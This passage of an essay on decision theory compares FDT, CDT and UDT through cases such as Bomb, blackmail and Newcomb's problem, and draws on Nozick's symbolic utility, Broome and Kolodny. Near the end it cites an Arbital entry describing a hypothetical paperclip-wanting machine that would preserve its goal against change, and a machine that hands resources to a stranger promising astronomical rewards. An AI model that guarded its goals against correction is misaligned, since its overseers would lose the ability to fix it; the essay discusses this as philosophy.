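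The comparison with gambling has a weakness, because a gambler who has lost owes his stake whatever he does next, while the agent in Bomb can still save her life by paying $100. Demski's rule about posing problems also assumes that we should judge her choice by the odds before the prediction, which is what people dispute in counterfactual mugging. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 essay, argues that critics overlook that the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure. But MacAskill mentions the simulation when he describes the case, and he denies that it should matter to her once she can see the bomb.

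Another commenter on his essay points out that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, a real bomb means the predictor made a mistake, and updateless decision theory (UDT) also recommends Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. An agent who cares only about herself might reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and nothing she chooses will affect her if she is simulated. An agent who follows UDT can't reason this way, because UDT assigns utilities to complete histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". She has to care about her copies as she cares about herself.

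*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. This makes the objection to FDT clearer, but it doesn't settle whether she is allowed to care more about herself than about a simulation of her. If she is, part of the disagreement over Bomb is about what an agent is allowed to want.

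### Cheaper and stranger cases

The same objection can be made without an outcome as horrible as the bomb. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, and who is certain he will never be in such a situation again. If the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, FDT recommends refusing. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But Schwarz admits that Yudkowsky and Soares would find it irrational to pay, and that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

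His other example more clearly separates following FDT from benefiting from it. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT follower with the same father would stay childless and be happier.

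Demski's reply about unlucky gamblers doesn't help here, since every follower of FDT in this position ends up miserable. A defender of FDT might say that Schwarz's comparison is unfair because it gives the follower of CDT a father who followed FDT. If we compare only people whose fathers used the same rule as they do, most of the would-be followers of CDT were never born. But the son's disposition had no effect on his father. Under FDT, the son chooses as if he were also determining what his father did, and he is miserable for the rest of his life as a result.

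None of this shows that followers of FDT value their rule for its own sake. They may care only about money, safety and their families, as Smart's opponents cared only about welfare. The charge of rule worship is that they keep following the rule when their reason for having it no longer applies. They think the reason still applies, because they think a choice can be connected with a prediction that somebody made long ago. Critics who make the charge assume that such connections stop mattering once the agent knows what was predicted, so they can't use the charge to prove it.

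### Changing what the agent wants

An agent who values certain acts for their own sake can get many of the same benefits without changing her decision rule. Schwarz suggests that someone designing a successful agent for a world like ours could keep CDT and adjust the agent's utilities.

He considers a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her clone. If both confess, they each get five years in prison, and if both stay silent, they each get one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But suppose she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. The totals are then:

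| | Clone silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| She confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now at least as good whatever the clone does, so CDT permits it. CDT recommends silence if she thinks there is any chance that the clone will stay silent.

Pride can do the same for a victim of blackmail. Suppose a man would lose 10 units of utility if he were exposed and 2 if he paid. If giving in would also hurt his pride by more than 8 units, CDT recommends that he refuse. A blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten him. His pride protects him only because it is real. If he merely thought it useful to seem proud, he would pay when the demand arrived.

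Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. His suggestion also shows that we can't tell which decision rule a person follows from how she responds to blackmail. She may refuse because she follows FDT, or because she follows CDT and is proud. Both would refuse if a blackmailer mistakenly threatened them anyway, but the proud person would get something she wants by refusing, while an FDT follower with ordinary preferences would not.

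The same is true in Bomb. A woman who would rather burn to death than betray a principle could take Left while following CDT perfectly. We might think her values terrible, but CDT would serve them as well as any rule could. A critic who thinks nobody should value a principle that highly has to criticise her preferences.

### What a principle can stand for

Valuing a principle can also be reasonable. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) distinguishes what an act symbolises from what it causes and what it is evidence for. If an act stands for something a person values, the act may take on some of that value, which he calls its symbolic utility.

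Nozick takes the idea of symbolic utility partly from Freud, who thought that a compulsive hand-washer may be symbolically removing guilt. As that example suggests, symbolic utility can do harm. People have died in duels to defend their honour, and Nozick thinks that some drug laws survive because they symbolise reducing drug use, whatever their actual effects. But he doubts that we would be better off without any such meanings. A romantic gesture is worth making for what it expresses, and keeping to a principle can likewise express that one is cooperative or rational.

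Some of the benefits of principles are practical. If a person adopts the principle of never snacking between meals, each snack comes to stand for all the others, so the harm that regular snacking would do to her health weighs against this one. If she has put years of effort into the principle, she has a further reason not to break it, because she will doubt that she could keep to a new one. Nozick points out that someone who hates wasting theatre tickets can buy them in advance to get herself out of the house on a wet evening, even though economists advise people to ignore costs they can't recover. She might be wise to refuse a pill that would stop her from ever caring about money already spent.

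The practical benefit of holding a principle can depend on valuing it for other reasons. If a man says that he keeps his promises because doing so reassures his partners, they may wonder what he will do when somebody offers him more to break one. Nozick says he would want such a man to believe that the principle is correct, and adds that this belief could be useful even if the idea of a correct principle made no sense. Parfit's traveller would have got home if he had believed firmly enough that people should pay their debts. This explains why being attached to a principle can be worthwhile, but it is not evidence that the principle is true.

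Nozick includes symbolic utility in a formula for what he calls the decision-value of an act:

DV(A) = W_c × CEU(A) + W_e × EEU(A) + W_s × SU(A).

CEU(A) and EEU(A) are the expected utilities that CDT and EDT give to the act, SU(A) is its symbolic utility, and the W's are weights. He uses CDT and EDT together because hardly anyone trusts either completely. Two-boxers waver if the transparent box contains only $1, and one-boxers waver if it contains $900,000.

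Suppose someone gives CDT a weight of 0.9 and EDT a weight of 0.1. In the standard Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under CDT, and one-boxing is worth $979,000 more under EDT. The weighted difference is 0.1 × $979,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $97,000 in favour of one-boxing. But suppose taking both boxes also symbolises, for her, being rational and not giving way to sentiment. If this adds more than $97,000 to the value of two-boxing after weighting, she takes both.

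Nozick similarly suggests that the causal decision theorists who accept that they will end up poorer than one-boxers, and console themselves that the predictor rewards irrationality, attach great utility, perhaps symbolic, to being rational as they understand it. He also says that it would be hard to tell such a person from someone who gives EDT no weight. Raising the stakes could help distinguish them. If the opaque box might contain a billion dollars, the weighted advantage of one-boxing for the woman in the example rises to about $98 million. Someone whose attachment to being rational is worth $200,000 would then take only the opaque box, whereas someone who gives EDT no weight would still take both.

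Nozick also considers the self-recommendation test. He imagines pills that turn people into consistent followers of a particular principle. CDT would recommend the EDT pill in a world full of Newcomb's problems with large prizes, and EDT would recommend the CDT pill in a world full of cases where an attractive career is a sign of a disease but doesn't cause it. Nozick expects new complications if following a particular principle has symbolic utility of its own, but doesn't work them out. The most obvious is that a person might refuse the better pill because taking it would symbolise giving up on reason.

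### Consistency for its own sake

Someone might also want a rule to approve of itself simply because they dislike any sort of inconsistency. Niko Kolodny's 2005 paper *Why Be Rational?* asks whether we have reason to be coherent as such. Suppose a woman believes that she has conclusive reason to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go. She is being irrational, but Kolodny denied that this gives her a reason to go beyond whatever reasons she already has for seeing a doctor. Rationality seems to make a demand on her because she believes those reasons exist.

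If an agent has good reasons for each choice her decision rule recommends, what does she gain if the rule also recommends itself? Nozick raises a related doubt about whether people should have principles in order to be consistent. Acts can conflict only with a principle, not with one another, so someone who merely wanted to avoid inconsistency could do so by having no principles. Similarly, a person could avoid having a decision rule that undermines itself by having no settled rule.

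But the best arguments for the self-recommendation test do not depend on caring about consistency. The prospect of losing $979,000 gives a CDT agent a reason to change her rule even if she does not. Pettigrew's argument from contradiction is about whether a theory of rational choice is true. A hiker has reason to distrust a map that shows the same bridge in two places, even if she does not care whether maps are tidy.

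Kolodny's question is more troubling where an inconsistency does no harm. The woman in Schwarz's lottery example comes to hope she didn't buy her ticket, but she has no choices left and loses nothing. If someone insists that her rule must still be flawed, it's fair to ask what reason she has to mind. The question also applies to those who would reserve "rational" for rules that endorse themselves. Nozick considers the suggestion that we value acting rationally because we are rational and value what we are. He thinks we would have to say what acting rationally is good for to get beyond "simple self-praise".

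### Whether only outcomes should count

The main reply in defense of the test is that only outcomes should count. Yudkowsky says that in decision-determined problems we don't care what "ritual of cognition" leads to the decision, just as the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't care why someone takes one box. He allows that the ritual may matter indirectly, since another player may need to know how someone thinks to predict what she will do. On this view, an agent who adds $979,000 to the value of CDT because she enjoys using it is counting something she should leave out.

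Nesov agrees that preferences are about how the world should be, not about cognitive rituals such as following CDT. But he concedes that a person's thinking is part of the world, so she may have preferences about it. If she prefers a world in which she reasons causally to one in which she doesn't, she is ranking outcomes, so the instruction to count only outcomes no longer excludes her attachment to causal reasoning.

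A defender of the test might reply that an outcome should include only money, health and the like. But we don't normally describe outcomes so narrowly. The chess player cares whether she found the winning move herself, and a decision theory that ignored this would give her bad advice about whether to use a computer. Letting outcomes include anything at all also raises a problem, which John Broome explained in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*.

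Broome imagines a man who prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem to go in a circle. He can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. There are then four outcomes, and the circle disappears. But if we always allow such replies, nobody's preferences can be circular, and the requirement that they not be circular rules nothing out.

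Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The man's reply then succeeds if it is rational to mind cowardice, but it would fail if he had distinguished the outcomes by the colour of the brochure, which he had no reason to care about. This solution is principled, but it requires judging which preferences are rational, and a follower of Hume would refuse to do that.

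To apply Broome's principle to decision rules, we have to ask whether it is rational to prefer $1,000 obtained by following CDT to $1,000 obtained by following EDT. For many causal decision theorists, the answer depends on whether CDT is correct. They take pride in two-boxing because they think it is the rational choice. If they became convinced that it was a mistake, they would lose that pride, just as someone stops longing for Hume's fruit on learning that it tastes bad. That is a good reason to leave their pride out of the self-recommendation test. The test is meant to help decide whether CDT is correct, and it can't do that if its result depends on pride that rests on the assumption that CDT is correct.

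That reason doesn't apply to someone who just likes CDT and would go on liking it even if it were wrong. But we can still leave her liking out of the test, just as a drug trial controls for patients' faith in the drug. Researchers do this to find out what the drug does apart from that faith, without claiming that faith is irrational or never makes anyone feel better. In the same way, we can ask how well CDT serves the agent's other ends. By that measure, CDT does $979,000 worse on Monday than one-boxing would.

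If we limit the test like this, its result is no longer advice. An agent who values following CDT at $1,000,000 has no reason to give up CDT merely because she would do so if she didn't value following it. The test should also exclude nothing more than attachments to the rules we are comparing. If we excluded pride and honesty because they too concern how a person acts, we would be testing the rules on people who care about very little.

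Nozick identifies a technical obstacle to treating every attachment as a feature of outcomes. What an act symbolises can depend on the alternatives. Staying silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma expresses cooperation because of its place in the whole table of payoffs, including the other player's. Savage's theory has no natural place for this, because it treats an act simply as a function from states to outcomes. Treating attachments as features of outcomes also threatens a regress. If an agent's reasons for acting affect how much she values the act, and we add that value to the act's consequences, she has a new reason for acting, which may change the value again. This is one of Nozick's grounds for giving symbolic utility a separate term in his formula. Anyone who wants to work out the price of an attachment, as in the $979,000 example, must therefore first specify exactly what the agent is attached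 to.

### Features that reflection preserves

An agent will usually want to keep some features of her own mind even if she has no attachment to her rule. Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he knows that he would kill people if he took it. He would have this reason to refuse even if he didn't value his own character for its own sake.

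The example comes from *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. The term means any feature that can vary between agents even though each agent would preserve its own version. A machine that wants only paperclips would keep its goal, just as Gandhi would keep his. Both goals pass the reflective test, so we can't use the test to decide which is better. The definition applies only when other things are equal, since Gandhi might take the pill if refusing it would somehow cause more deaths, just as the agent who loves CDT would abandon it for a large enough prize.

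Arbital contrasts such features with faults that an agent would want to correct. A self-modifying machine that struggles to understand general relativity or keeps losing at poker has a reason to improve, because these failings get in the way of almost anything it might want. Wanting paperclips doesn't get in the way of making them, so however clever the machine becomes, it won't discover that its goal was a mistake by its own standards.

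As with goals, an agent who updates by conditionalisation will want its successors to share its prior probabilities, or to start from those probabilities updated on what it has learned. For example, someone who takes very seriously the tiny chance that a stranger can grant astronomically large rewards may hand over her money whenever a stranger promises one. She considers this a good bet and would build a successor that makes it too.

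Reflection can lead an agent to change her decision rule. A CDT agent who expects predictors to examine her later, for example, will not preserve plain CDT. But reflection doesn't lead every agent to the same rule. Arbital lists UDT and the successor rule that CDT recommends as different rules that both seem consistent under reflection. An agent following either one would regard a switch to the other as a loss. If both are stable, we can't choose between them by asking whether the agents who follow them endorse them, just as we can't choose between Gandhi and the paperclip machine that way.

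It doesn't follow that the choice between the two decision rules is a matter of taste. Gandhi and the machine disagree about what should happen, whereas the two decision-makers may want the same things and have the same beliefs about the boxes, and still disagree about how to get what they want. There could be a fact about which of them is right that neither would discover by consulting its own rule.

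A commenter on the Arbital entry suggests that a machine's designers need not settle such questions in advance, because they could build it to adopt whatever decision theory and prior probabilities people would endorse after reflection. The reply is that this may only move the problem into the machine's model of human judgment. If the model captures how people usually choose but represents them as simple maximisers of expected value, it could work well in ordinary cases and still advise handing everything to the stranger who makes the astronomical promise. If people who reflect carefully end up with different rules depending on where they started, the designers would still have to decide whose reflection the machine should follow.
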